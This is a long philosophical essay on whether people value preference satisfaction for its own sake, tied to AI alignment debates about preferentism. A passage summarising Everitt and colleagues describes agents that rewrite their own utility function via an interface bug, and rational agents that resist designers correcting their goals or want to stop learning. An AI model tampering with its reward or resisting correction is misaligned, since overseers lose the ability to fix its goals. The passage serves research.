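# Do humans value preference satisfaction for its own sake, or do they reason their way to it?

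## What the question asks

People prefer one job to another, or a friend's recovery to her decline. They also seem to care more generally that things go as they prefer, whatever they prefer, and that other people respect their wishes. This general concern could be a basic part of human motivation, or people could arrive at it by reasoning. The question belongs to moral philosophy and psychology. It has also become a practical question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because much of that field aims to align AI with human preferences.

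Suppose a machine offers to make all of Ruth's decisions for her, including her choice of job, flat and dinner. It knows her standards well, has no agenda of its own, and would choose better by those standards than she does. Ruth believes all of this but still hesitates.

Real people hesitate over much weaker offers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over. The paper opens with a fictional woman, Maya, who lets an agent rebook a flight and answer her landlord but balks when it offers to write up her therapy journal and negotiate her pay. Respondents who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, so part of the hesitation looks like doubt about its competence. But even after adjusting for trust, people who feared a less exciting or fulfilling life wanted to hand over less. Nobody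 promised these respondents an agent that would choose better than they do, so the survey doesn't settle Ruth's case. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an offer closer to hers, in which a very capable AI decides for people whom to date, how to vote and what to eat. It predicts that many people would accept for convenience, but this prediction is based on an interpretation of recent trends, and nobody has tested it.

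Ruth may hesitate because she does not really believe the promise, even if she says she does. She may enjoy choosing. She may expect her standards to change and want to be able to act on the new ones. Or she may think that a life someone else directs is not hers, however well it goes.

If Ruth's standards include a wish to decide for herself, a machine that chose well by those standards would often have to leave the choice to her. The offer must therefore cover only her standards for how things turn out, not who decides. The machine would then satisfy more of her preferences about jobs and flats than she can, but she is reluctant to give up autonomy, which means deciding for oneself about one's own life. Wanting one's preferences satisfied and wanting others to respect them usually amount to the same thing in practice, but they differ in Ruth's case.

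### Preferences, satisfaction and value

A preference is an agent's ranking of one state of affairs above another, or what the *Preferences* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a subjective comparative evaluation. Most preferences are object-directed, meaning they concern a particular thing, such as music or a friend's recovery. A preference for preference satisfaction would instead be a wish for whatever one prefers, now or later, to come about.

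In this question, a preference is satisfied when what the person wants happens, whether or not they find out or feel pleased. Suppose Ruth wants a sick friend to recover, and the friend does, but they have lost touch and Ruth never hears about it. Her preference is still satisfied. It would not be satisfied if the friend died and someone told Ruth that the friend had recovered, even though Ruth would feel pleased.

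According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once defined preference in terms of pleasure, so that a person preferred whatever gave her more of it. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use rankings instead, which made preference the basic concept. Ethics changed in a similar way. Jeremy Bentham based utilitarianism on happiness and suffering, but later versions generally moved towards the fulfilment of preferences, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* notes. Some philosophers now hold that preference satisfaction is the only thing good in itself, though few of them would count every preference. Their claim is about what is good, so it could be true even if nobody wanted preference satisfaction for its own sake.

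Alexandra Zinke, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, points out that if satisfaction is a match between preferences and facts, we can produce it either by changing the facts to fit the preferences or by changing the preferences to fit the facts. She thinks changing the preferences is sometimes morally right, but that it is hard to tell when.

Something has terminal value for a person if she values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if she values it because it leads to something else she values. Money is the usual example of instrumental value. Something can have both kinds of value, as when a person runs for her health and also loves running. Reflection means examining one's values with more information, time and attention to consistency, and revising them accordingly.

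### Three questions in one

"Do humans value preference satisfaction for its own sake, or do they reason their way to it?" combines three questions, though it sounds like a choice between two options. The first is about structure, namely whether a person values preference satisfaction for its own sake. The second is about origin, or whether the value was inborn, learned from others, or inferred. The third is about justification, or whether good reasons support the value, even if no one has ever considered them.

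Whether people value something for its own sake is a separate question from how they came to value it. A student hears an argument that strangers' suffering matters as much as her friends' suffering, finds no flaw in it, and starts giving money away. Twenty years later she has forgotten the argument and simply cares about the strangers. She reached the value by reflection and now holds it for its own sake, so both descriptions in the question fit her. Conversely, a climber may have an inborn fear of heights, think it over, and keep it purely as a means of staying alive.

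Whether someone values a thing for its own sake is also a separate question from whether that value is justified. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of a man who wants, for its own sake, to count the blades of grass in a field, even though this harms his health and friendships. The example illustrates an old dispute about whether reason can choose our ends. For David Hume, reason can work out how to reach our ends but cannot choose them, so the man could be fully informed, make no error of reasoning, and go on counting. For Immanuel Kant, and in different ways for Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, rationality also requires valid ends, and counting grass is not one. Gabriel does not take a side, but he notes that even the philosophers who think reason selects ends agree on little about which ones.

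The answer to this dispute determines what people can learn about their values by reflecting. If Hume is right, Ruth can correct her factual mistakes and find where her values conflict, but she can't discover that the terminal values that remain are mistaken. On the Kantian view, she could also discover that she ought to value something she has never cared about.

A terminal value isn't necessarily arbitrary, though people often use the two words together. An arbitrary value is one that no reasoning supports over its alternatives, so an equally rational agent could lack it. The grass-counter's goal is plausibly arbitrary in this sense. Wanting to be free of pain is also terminal, but many philosophers think everyone has reason to want that. Showing that people value preference satisfaction for its own sake therefore wouldn't show that the value is arbitrary.

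People most often confuse the origin of a value with its justification. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge them. Such an argument also needs the premise that the process behind the value had no tendency to track what is worth valuing. The human sense of number presumably evolved too, but nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that two and two make four.

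In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala proposes that humans have an innate drive to see the preferences of people they care about fulfilled. He gives the example of a friend who collected ball-jointed dolls. He has no interest in dolls, but the thought of her getting a new one pleased him because he could imagine how much she would like it. On his account, people constantly simulate one another in order to get along at all, and the drive also makes them value the outcomes that the simulated person would want. The hypothesis addresses origin (the drive is innate) and structure (the value is terminal), but not justification. It also concerns other people's preferences, which is not quite Ruth's situation, and it rests largely on introspection and everyday examples.

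### Four candidate answers

Perhaps the concern is an arbitrary terminal value. Ruth wants her own preferences to govern her life, she wants this for its own sake, and no argument favours wanting it over not wanting it. On this answer, if she had an equally clever and well-informed twin who lacked the concern and took the machine's offer, neither sister would have made a mistake.

Alternatively, Ruth's concern may be a means to good results. She may guard her decisions because other people usually know her less well than she knows herself and have interests of their own. Jessica Taylor, in *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, treats autonomy as an instrumental goal, useful to someone whose other goals will change. If Ruth values autonomy only as a means, a guarantee of good results over a lifetime of changing goals should remove her hesitation. This is hard to test in practice, since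 people rarely fully trust such a guarantee, and a habit of guarding one's choices could outlast its purpose.

A more ambitious answer is that reason supports the concern, so the twin who accepts has missed something. This answer belongs to the tradition of Kant, who based the dignity of every rational being on autonomy. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) examines the version held by the contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard. It treats autonomy's objective value, which does not depend on anyone wanting autonomy, as something philosophers must establish before arguing against paternalism, the practice of taking decisions away from people. On this answer, Ruth need not have worked through an argument for that value herself, as long as a sound one exists.

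The deflationary answer is that there is no separate preference for satisfaction. Ruth wants the flat by the river. By the definition above, that preference is satisfied exactly when she gets the flat, so wanting it satisfied looks like just wanting the flat. "I want my preferences satisfied" would then summarise her wants without adding another. Zinke's point gives this answer some support. If Ruth cared about satisfaction as such, a drug that made her adore her present flat should suit her about as well as moving, and most people would probably find that a strange offer to someone who wants to live by the river. Defenders of this answer still have to explain why she hesitates over the machine. They would presumably say that making her own choices is another particular thing she wants.

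Some of these answers are compatible. A person can value deciding for herself both as a means and for its own sake, and reasons can support a means as well as an end. But by definition, nothing can be both arbitrary and supported by reason.

### Why alignment researchers care

If human preferences only summarize what people want, an AI system can treat them as data about which outcomes to produce, but that is not enough if people also have a stake in having their preferences respected. Much alignment work does not address this issue. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, so a machine aligned with preferences counts as aligned with values too.

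Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common this is in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% never said what they meant by values. The 82% is a large share, but both figures need some caution. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it was likely to lean towards preferences. The reviewers' agreement on the preference question was also only moderate after correction for chance.

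Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this way of working the preferentist approach and break it into four theses:

- Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number) can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
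- An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate.

They describe these four views as a cluster and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. They reject all four as foundations. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

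Ruth's case is awkward for the thesis about a single person because the thesis doesn't say which preferences to count. A perfectly aligned machine would take over her life if her preferences covered only how things turn out, but would mostly leave her alone if they also included a preference about who decides. The thesis also doesn't say what to do about preferences that the machine itself has altered. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this second objection, arguing that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, that definition doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

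The four candidate answers would lead a machine to infer different things about Ruth. Systems that learn preferences from behaviour often assume what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability that a person makes a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she nearly always chooses what is best for her. If Ruth turns the machine down and U covers only outcomes, her refusal counts as noise and lowers the estimate of β. But if she values deciding for its own sake, the refusal was not an error, and U is missing a term. If she guards her decisions only as a means, U may be correct, and the refusal is evidence that she expects the machine to do worse than it promises. The machine cannot tell which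 reading is right from the refusal alone, because she behaves the same way in each case.

The other practical question is whether an AI system would respect human preferences if nobody had trained it to. If reason supports respecting them, a good enough reasoner might come to do so on its own. If the value is arbitrary, we couldn't expect that, and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, would apply in full. If respecting preferences is a means to something else, an AI system would do it only for as long as it served the system's own goals.

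## Wanting things and wanting one's preferences satisfied

The deflationary answer is that "I want my preferences satisfied" only summarises what a person already wants. But the sentence has two readings, and this answer is much easier to defend on one of them. Suppose Ruth says she wants to live next door to the best cook in town. She may be thinking of Marta, who happens to be the best cook, and would still want to live beside Marta if a better cook moved to town. Or she may want to live beside whoever is the best cook, and would then no longer care about living beside Marta. Philosophers call a want for a particular thing *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and a want for whatever fits a description *de dicto* ("about what is said").

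"I want what I prefer" divides in the same way:

- De re: for every p, if Ruth prefers p, then Ruth wants p.
- De dicto: Ruth wants it to be true that, for every p, if Ruth prefers p, then p.

Anyone who prefers anything fits the de re formula more or less by definition. To fit the de dicto formula, Ruth must also have a want about her own preferences. Only this extra want is a preference for preference satisfaction.

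An agent can pursue all its goals without also wanting its preferences satisfied. A chess program can rank positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, search ahead and choose its moves accordingly, without referring to its own preferences. If a programmer added the goal "achieve whatever your goals are", the program would play the same moves. The same is largely true of people with settled tastes. Ruth can pursue her flat by the river without ever thinking about her preferences as such.

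The object of the extra want is also odd. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) considered a person who wants a life in which all his desires, "whatever their objects", are fulfilled. He thought a theory that counts only desires about one's own life should exclude this one. He compared its fulfilment to what philosophers call a Cambridge change, in which something new becomes true of a thing although nothing happens to it. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut one more cheek. Similarly, when the friend Ruth has lost touch with recovers, Ruth's life becomes one in which another of her desires is fulfilled, but nothing in it has changed. Parfit was asking which desires affect how well a life goes, so his comparison doesn't show that nobody has the general want, but it does make it harder to see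 what someone with that want would be seeking beyond the friend's recovery.

### Judging by present or by later preferences

Ruth would make the same choices on either reading as long as her preferences stay fixed and she knows what they are. To find out whether someone has the general want, we need cases where their preferences change.

Let u0 be an agent's current utility function, and uT the one it will have when the outcome arrives. An agent that wants particular things chooses the action with the highest expected u0. An agent that wants its later preferences satisfied, whatever they turn out to be, chooses the action with the highest expected uT, where uT may depend on what the agent does.

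Suppose Ruth loves music, and her life satisfies that love to 60%. A pill would replace it with a love of pebbles, which a nearby beach would satisfy to 100%. After taking the pill she would rarely go to concerts, so her new life would satisfy her old love of music to only 10%.

| | Score by u0 (music) | Score by uT (whatever she loves later) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth refuses the pill | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ruth takes the pill | 0.1 | 1.0 |

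If Ruth is a u0 agent, she refuses because pebbles are worth nothing to her now, even though she would come to adore them. If she is a uT agent, she accepts, but she must assume that fully satisfying a love of pebbles counts for as much as fully satisfying a love of music, a comparison the u0 agent can avoid. This is a substantial assumption because utility functions don't come with a common scale.

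Real people could be a mixture. Suppose Ruth ranks outcomes by u0 + w · uT, where w is the weight she gives to satisfying her later preferences. Refusing is then worth 0.6 + 0.6w and taking the pill is worth 0.1 + w, so she takes it only if w is greater than 1.25. If she refuses, she doesn't care about later satisfaction enough to outweigh the lost music, but she might still care about it quite a lot.

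A refusal would not show that Ruth values the satisfaction of her preferences as such, because an agent can protect its preferences for other reasons. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems and found where it fails.

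In their model, an agent acts step by step, and any action may also rewrite the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agents differ in how they evaluate a future from time t:

- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1), so it scores each step k by the utility function it will have by then.
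- A realistic agent maximises the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t, so it scores every step by its current utility function, and it correctly predicts how its altered self would behave.
- An ignorant agent also uses its current utility function, but it plans as if rewriting itself would have no effect on its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues call a uT agent "hedonistic", though the label has nothing to do with pleasure. They proved that such an agent does best by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, because its expected total is then the highest possible, 1/(1−γ), whatever happens in the world (10 when γ = 0.9). Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in the text interface it uses to enter moves. By typing a command instead of a move, it can permanently set its own utility to 1, after which it has no reason to play well. A realistic agent would not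 use the bug, because it judges the future by its current utility function, and its altered self would lose at chess. The ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident.

According to the theorem about realistic agents, if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. This holds only for situations the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that losing positions look like wins. The paper also describes drawbacks. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it will want to stop learning.

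The utility functions in this model range over actions and observations, so they can't include a preference about the agent's own preferences. A realistic agent therefore has only object-directed preferences, and it protects them only because losing them would lead to less of what it wants. A person who refuses to let anyone tamper with her tastes may do so for the same reason. An agent that cares only about later satisfaction, by contrast, gives up its preferences. The theorems show what follows from each way of evaluating the future, but they don't establish which way a rational being must use or which way people do use.

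### Pills and machines

Parfit describes a case in which almost everyone seems to side with u0. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if unfulfilled for an hour. You will always have ample supplies, and the injections feel like nothing in particular. The rest of your day goes on as before.

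If what matters is the total amount of desire fulfilment, weighted by the strength of each desire, the drug benefits you. Your desire not to be an addict would be frustrated, but you would easily fulfil a long series of stronger desires. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible and supposes that most people would not welcome the injection.

This case is better evidence than the pebble pill. Ruth would have to give up music for pebbles, so she could refuse even if she had a considerable wish for later satisfaction. Taking the drug is only a minor inconvenience, so people who had such a wish should feel at least some temptation, as they would if offered a large sum of money for a similar inconvenience. Most readers probably feel none. Their reaction may also have other causes, since people have good reasons to fear real addictions and may not fully believe the promise about supplies. Parfit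 also relied on what he expected people to say rather than surveying them.

One could defend the wish for satisfaction by limiting it to desires that a person is willing to have. Parfit considers a rule like this, which excludes any desire its owner would prefer not to have, but rejects it because of pain. Someone in agony desperately wants the agony to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, since if she didn't mind her state she wouldn't be in pain. The rule would exclude her desire and so imply that her agony isn't bad for her. Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and in forming that preference you have already taken the morning desires into account.

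People may refuse such offers because they don't vividly imagine how satisfied they would be, but *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) gives an example of a refusal with a different cause. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence, as she wants to, and doesn't mind that everyone else is miserable. In the second, she hates her life of toil and doesn't care that everyone else flourishes. She knows that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the life of toil because she cares about other people when she makes the choice.

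Heathwood holds that the better life for a person is the one with the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, counting the desires she has within that life. On this theory of welfare, the decadent life would be better for the Samaritan. She prefers the life that is worse for her, which Heathwood regards as an ordinary case of self-sacrifice. So even if satisfaction is what makes a life go well, it doesn't follow that people want as much of it as they can get.

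*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about theories of well-being, describes an extreme version of the pebble pill, a machine that uses neurosurgery to make you want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates you again, but you lose any motivation to change things and sink into lethargy. The paper assumes that nobody should enter the machine, then examines how someone who equates well-being with satisfied desires could explain why. Zinke imagines a similar device that adjusts everybody's preferences to the world as it is. She says that plugging everyone in often seems wrong to her, but allows that some readers won't share her reaction.

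These machines change more than the number of satisfied preferences. The desire machine makes its patient approve of every injustice in the world and give up all her projects. People may object to these effects without having any view about preference satisfaction, so their reactions to the machines are weaker evidence than their reactions to Parfit's drug.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has also written about the problem that arises if people can do well by engineering their preferences to fit the facts. His approach, as *The Desire Machine* describes it, relies on making a person's judgements about what is good cohere with one another. The judgements people form about a life by living it serve as data, much as observations do in science. The paper objects that someone who had been through the machine would judge her new life to be excellent, so her judgement would count in favour of using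 it. It adds that each person lives only one life and so has only one datum, which is not enough to guide changes of desire along the way.

A simpler version of the coherence approach would let people change their desires only in ways that extend their existing ones. This rules out the machine, but it also rules out growing up, since an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of what she wanted at five. Most adults don't regard that change as a mistake. A strict u0 agent has the same problem. A child who judged every future by her wish to be an astronaut would have to resist becoming the woman who prefers to be a vet.

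People sometimes think it good to change a preference to fit the facts. In one of Zinke's examples, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, and her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. In another, Ann has grown up and wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while her husband wants the sea. They can't afford both and won't travel separately, so it would be better if one of them came to want what the other wants. Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when they can't be satisfied. This rule gives the intuitive verdicts, but she doubts that satisfaction alone can justify it. The justification would probably have to appeal to something like autonomy, or to a person's being the author of her own preferences.

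Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference at all. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. On this view, satisfying a preference someone already has is worthwhile because it prevents a frustration, but creating a new preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing.

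This view explains the reaction to Parfit's drug well, because the fulfilled morning desires add nothing and the frustrated wish not to be an addict makes things worse. It explains the reaction to the pebble pill less well. The pebbles no longer count in the pill's favour, but erasing Ruth's love of music also erases the 40% of it that was frustrated. If only the preferences she has at the time count, the pill leaves her with no frustrations and therefore better off, and a pill that erased her love of music without replacing it would have done just as well. To explain why she should refuse, we would have to say that her present love of music still counts after the pill has removed it.

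### Wanting not to be satisfied

If people can want their preferences satisfied, whatever those preferences are, they should also be able to want them frustrated. Suppose Tom is so ashamed of something he did that he wants none of his preferences to be satisfied. He also wants lunch, and he gets it. His preference for lunch is then satisfied and his wish that none be satisfied is frustrated, but this is not a paradox.

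Now suppose that none of Tom's other preferences is satisfied. If his wish that none of his preferences be satisfied is itself satisfied, then he has a satisfied preference, so the wish is not satisfied. If the wish is not satisfied, then none of his preferences is, which is what he wished for, so the wish is satisfied. This has the same structure as the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false".

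One reply is to arrange preferences in levels. Preferences at the bottom level concern the world, and those at each higher level concern only preferences below them. Tom's wish must then be that none of his lower-level preferences be satisfied, and it is satisfied if none of them are. But this means nobody can have a preference about all of their preferences, including that one. Zinke, who uses similar levels for another purpose, notes that a wish that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including that wish itself, doesn't belong at any level. She leaves open whether such wishes make sense.

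We could instead allow Tom's sweeping wish but say that in the troublesome case it is neither satisfied nor frustrated, just as some philosophers say that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. This complicates the definition of satisfaction, since a preference could then fail to be satisfied without being frustrated. It also has the strange result that whether anything is wrong with Tom's wish depends on whether he got lunch.

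A defender of the deflationary answer might say that Tom only wants particular punishments, such as going hungry and losing his job, and that "I want none of my preferences satisfied" is a summary of them. That may be true of most people who feel like Tom. But Tom could ask his brother to find out what he wants, including things he hasn't thought of yet, and make sure he doesn't get any of it. This request makes sense, and no list of particular punishments would capture it.

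The positive wish has a milder problem. Suppose Ruth wants all her preferences satisfied, including this one, and everything else she wants comes about. We can then consistently say either that the general wish is satisfied or that it isn't, and no further fact decides which. If she instead wants only her other preferences satisfied, the problem disappears, and her wish still covers nearly everything she cared about.

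### What object-directed preferences leave over

The deflationary answer is wrong as a claim about meaning, because the de re and de dicto readings differ, Tom's request to his brother makes sense, and a uT agent would behave differently from a u0 agent. It could still be right as a claim about people, if nobody has the general want or if it has very little influence on those who do.

Object-directed preferences explain much of what might look like a concern for satisfaction. People pursue what they want and mind when they don't get it. They resist having their tastes rewritten, as a realistic agent would, and Parfit's drug doesn't tempt them. Even Ruth's hesitation over the machine that would make her decisions fits this explanation better, since a general wish for satisfaction would give her a reason to accept the offer.

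Care for a future self with different tastes is harder to explain this way. Suppose Ruth is thirty, finds gardening dull, and has good evidence that she will love it at seventy. Many people in her position would want their older selves to have a garden. If Ruth judged the future only by her present tastes, she would have no reason to provide one.

Ruth may simply want her older self to be happy, which is a desire for a particular thing. To separate this from a concern with satisfaction, we need a case where the older Ruth's feelings don't depend on what the younger one does. Suppose Ruth learns that in old age she will become religious and want a burial with certain rites, which she now thinks pointless. She can pay for the rites today or not, and the older Ruth will believe either way that she has paid. Paying would make no one happier, and it wouldn't serve the younger Ruth's own taste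 in funerals. If she pays anyway, she seems to care that her later preference is satisfied because it will be hers.

Some people would pay and others wouldn't. Heathwood observes that a person can know vividly what she will want later and still not be moved by it, as when she puts off going to the dentist. He also thinks it a sad fact that some people can't be made to care about their own future welfare at all. So more information doesn't automatically make people care. It is a further question whether a person who doesn't care is making a mistake, partly because Parfit came to doubt that desires alone give anyone reasons.

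A concern for the older Ruth's burial sits awkwardly with indifference to Parfit's drug, since both cases involve desires that lie in the future. One difference is that the older Ruth will want her burial whatever the younger one decides, while the morning desires will exist only if someone injects the drug. People may care about satisfying the preferences they are going to have anyway and see no point in creating new ones to satisfy. Ruth's ranking would then be

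U = u0 + w · (satisfaction of the later preferences she will have whatever she chooses)

With this ranking, she pays for the burial if w is large enough, but she refuses the pebble pill however large w is, because she would love pebbles only if she took the pill. The general want would exist, but it would be narrower than "whatever I come to prefer" suggests.

The boundary isn't sharp in ordinary life, because many choices shape the preferences by which people later judge them. Someone who emigrates or has a child will come to want things she would otherwise never have wanted. People also acquire tastes on purpose, for example by going to the opera until they like it, though the formula assigns no value to doing so. *The Desire Machine* suggests an explanation. A desire represents its object as good and can be more or less fitting, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. Satisfying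 a desire then adds to a person's well-being in proportion to how fitting the desire is. If people think about their tastes in this way, they will work at loving opera, but not pebbles, because they suspect that opera deserves love. This explanation would again rely more on the value of particular things. It wouldn't explain the burial case, since the younger Ruth considers the burial pointless.

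A similar remainder exists for other people's preferences. Someone buying a friend a present often wants her to have whatever she would like before he knows what that is. This is a de dicto want about the friend's preferences, and it resembles the drive Sotala describes in his story about the dolls. But the buyer may only want to see her pleased, so a burial is again the better test. Many people carry out a dead friend's funeral wishes even when they would have chosen differently and nobody would know if they ignored them.

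Everyday prudence doesn't show how strongly people care about their own later preferences. A thirty-year-old who pays into a pension may care about what she will want at seventy, whatever that is. But money is useful for nearly any purpose, so someone who is merely uncertain about her future tastes would save too.

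## Valuing preference satisfaction as a means

The easiest way to understand how someone could reason their way to a general concern for preference satisfaction is that they notice it serves their other ends. Ruth wants her life to go well. If it usually goes well when she gets what she prefers, and badly when other people overrule her, she has a reason to want her preferences satisfied even before she knows what they will be. This want would be de dicto, but she would hold it only because of what satisfying her preferences brings her.

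### Preferences as evidence of what is good for a person

When economists weigh up a public policy, they often measure its effect on people's welfare by how far it satisfies their preferences, and they estimate those preferences from what people would pay. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that welfare can't consist in preference satisfaction. People often prefer things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for her. But they still defend the use of preferences as evidence. A doctor can treat a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever without believing that the reading is the fever. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes like this:

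1. In choosing between x and y, Ruth is concerned with her own interests.
2. Her beliefs about x and y are true.
3. She is a reasonably good judge of which of them would serve her interests.
4. So if she prefers x, that is good though fallible evidence that x is better for her.
5. So anyone who wants her life to go well, including Ruth, has a reason to want her preference satisfied.

Hausman and McPherson stop at step 4 because they were defending welfare economics, not explaining what motivates people. Step 5 turns their conclusion into a reason to care about satisfying preferences. This reasoning would also explain much of the respect people show for each other's wishes. For example, someone who asks a friend what she wants for her birthday is asking the person most likely to know.

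Any of the three conditions can fail, as Hersch illustrates in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone who doesn't know what arsenic is might want the drink. Someone in a fragile emotional state might know that it will kill her but misjudge whether dying is good for her. Someone who makes neither mistake might still drink it because only her death will convince the authorities that millions of people's water contains arsenic. In a less extreme example, a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. Her preference isn't evidence that going without lunch is good for her, so on this argument nobody has a reason to satisfy it for her sake. Most people would probably still think it wrong to stop her, which suggests that they also respect preferences for other reasons.

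The argument also implies that people shouldn't mind missing what they preferred if they get something better. Kreitner's *Anti-preferences* describes a customer who orders chicken fricassee, gets steak au poivre by mistake, and thinks it is the best meal she has had in years. The mistake made her worse off on a strict preference theory, but better off on a theory that equates welfare with pleasure. If she values preference satisfaction purely as a guide to enjoyment, she should be glad of the mistake. Many diners probably would be, so the evidential account looks about right for restaurant orders.

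To use preferences as evidence, we need to know when the conditions hold, and it is hard to tell whether someone is a good judge of her own good without some view of what that good is. According to Hersch, Hausman relies on platitudes that don't depend on any philosophical theory, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. But where a platitude settles the matter, we don't need to consult anyone's preferences. Hersch therefore suggests a more charitable reading, on which we use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester for school uniforms.

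Hersch's main objection applies even on this reading. The same platitudes can also justify relying on other evidence, such as life satisfaction surveys, reports of how people felt the previous day, or life expectancy. When these conflict with people's preferences, the evidential account gives no reason to side with the preferences. Hersch is concerned with public policy, but the point also applies to Ruth. If her preferences matter only as evidence, a machine with better evidence about what is good for her should set them aside.

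In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) disagrees with Hausman and McPherson about what welfare is. He defends the view that a person is well off to the extent that her informed preferences are satisfied. These are the preferences she can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and they must be reasonably consistent with one another. They differ from her actual preferences, which may rest on mistakes, and from her ideal preferences, which she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. If she wants the poisoned drink only because she doesn't know what arsenic is, her preference isn't informed, so the theory doesn't imply that drinking it would be good for her.

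Hausman and McPherson think that no such conditions will help, because preferring x to y never makes x better for a person, however well informed she is. Fumagalli replies that defenders of the theory don't need a complete list of what makes a life good. They can also allow that satisfaction contributes to welfare through other goods, such as the pleasure of knowing that one got what one wanted. He admits that some cases are disputed, for example when people never find out that they got what they wanted, or when their preferences have nothing to do with their own lives. But he thinks many cases are not disputed, and that rival theories have disputed cases too.

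Fumagalli also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off than satisfying confused ones. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with and less money. This is plausible, but Hausman and McPherson could accept it, because we would expect the same if informed preferences were merely good evidence of welfare.

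Fumagalli's criticisms of the evidential account are more persuasive. Its conditions often fail, as Hausman acknowledges, and it is hard to check whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without relying on some theory of what welfare is. Fumagalli draws the second point from Sarch's *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015). He adds that platitudes about health and enjoyment don't help much in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree.

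If Fumagalli is right, satisfying Ruth's informed preferences is what her welfare consists in rather than a means to it, much as having working lungs is part of being healthy. But this view explains her hesitation over the machine no better than the evidential account does, unless she also has an informed preference to decide for herself.

### Not knowing what one will want

People often have to act before they know what they will prefer. In an example from *Preference for Flexibility and Dynamic Consistency*, Jane has to decide at eleven in the morning where to meet her friends for a drink that evening. The places differ only in the drinks they offer, and she always has just one. She doesn't know which drink she will want, so she has a reason to choose a place with a longer menu. If she did know, any place that served that drink would do.

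Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices of this kind. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers any menu at least as good as every smaller menu it contains. She may also consider two menus combined strictly better than either one alone. That would make no sense if she knew her taste, because the combined menu would then be worth exactly as much as the better of the two. We can write the value of a menu A as

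V(A) = Σ_s p(s) · max_{x in A} u(x, s)

Each state s is one way her tastes may turn out, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how much she would value option x if she had those tastes. She values a menu by finding the best option on it in each state and averaging those options' values, weighted by probability.

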